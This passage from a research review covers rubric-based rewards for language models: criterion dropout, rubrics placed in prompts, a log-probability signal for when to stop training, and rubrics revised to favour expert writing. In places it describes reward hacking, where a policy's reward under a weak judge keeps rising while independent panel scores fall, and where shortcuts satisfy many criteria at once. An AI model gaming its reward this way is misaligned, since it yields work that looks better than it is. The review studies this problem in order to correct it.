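With dropout, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without it. Over many steps each criterion keeps its relative weight, so the reward favours the same responses on average. Dropout mainly adds noise, especially for responses whose advantage depends on one criterion. A shortcut that satisfies many criteria at once can still raise the reward at every step.

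Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect further. If two such criteria each have a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that removes similar criteria together, which improved the gold reward a little more.

Motwani and colleagues tried dropout on fiction. Compared with using all criteria at once, dropout raised the win rate against the original model from 57.5% to 65.7% on one benchmark but lowered it from 61.1% to 55.4% on another. Dropout also can't add a missing criterion. A method called RIFL adds penalties for known faults, but Yang and colleagues note that someone has to write those penalties.

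### Putting the rubric in the prompt

A model that sees the criteria first can often meet ones it would otherwise overlook. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the untrained model's prompt, the panel's average reward on medical questions rose from 0.25 to 0.75. After training with the weak judge, the model reached at most 0.38 without seeing the rubric.

This suggests a way to train without a judge, called self-distillation. The model would write answers with the rubric in its prompt and then learn to produce similar answers without the rubric. Judge errors would no longer affect training, but the model could still misunderstand the criteria, and its answers could still have faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

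Mahmoud and colleagues used the comparison to decide when to stop training. They took answers $y$ that the policy wrote with the rubric $C$ in its prompt $x$, and measured the average difference per token:

$$\Delta = \ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \pi(y \mid x, C)$$

Averaged over many answers, $\Delta$ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With a weak judge, the training reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so it did not indicate when the panel's score had peaked. Calculating $\Delta$ requires only the policy's probabilities, so developers could use it when repeated grading by a panel would be too expensive.

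### Rewards anchored to expert writing

Another remedy is to revise the rubric until it favours expert work. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed a section from published computer science papers and had language models write a replacement. Without a rubric, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 chose the machine-written section over the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With a standard machine-written rubric, the machine-written section won every comparison.

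Li and colleagues conclude that these judges give expert prose too little credit. This conclusion assumes that the published sections were better, but Li and colleagues did not ask readers to compare the two. Xia and colleagues found that reward models underrate human stories, which gives the conclusion some support.

The original rubrics were long checklists of claims and results that a section should contain, so they favoured sections that tried to summarise the whole paper. This resembles the imbalance in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics. The remedy works as follows:

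1. Collect expert texts and have a model write competing versions.
2. Use a set of instructions to generate a rubric for each text, then score both versions.
3. Show another model the cases where the expert text lost, and have it revise the instructions to favour the expert text for reasons of real quality.
4. Train the writing model on the new rubrics, then look for remaining differences from expert writing and repeat.

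This setup resembles a GAN with human-readable rubrics in place of the discriminator. The revised rubrics gave more weight to economy and careful selection of detail than to broad coverage. On papers not used in the revision, the expert text went from 4.2 points behind the machine-written text to 2.8 points ahead.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the revised rubrics. They scaled the scores so that the human text always received 10.

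| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 |

These scores come from rubrics designed to favour human writing, so they may partly reward superficial signs of it. For paper sections, the best check is a third rubric not used in training, on which the model's score rose from 8.4 to 9.6. In small blind tests, the researchers preferred the trained model to the original by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. Independent readers have not yet confirmed this preference.

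Scores under the revised rubrics also depended on the judge. When GPT-5.6 used the second of the three rubrics for paper sections, eight of the ten models still scored above the human authors. The weaker Qwen3.5-27B scored machine-written stories and Wikipedia sections above the human ones even with rubrics revised to favour experts.
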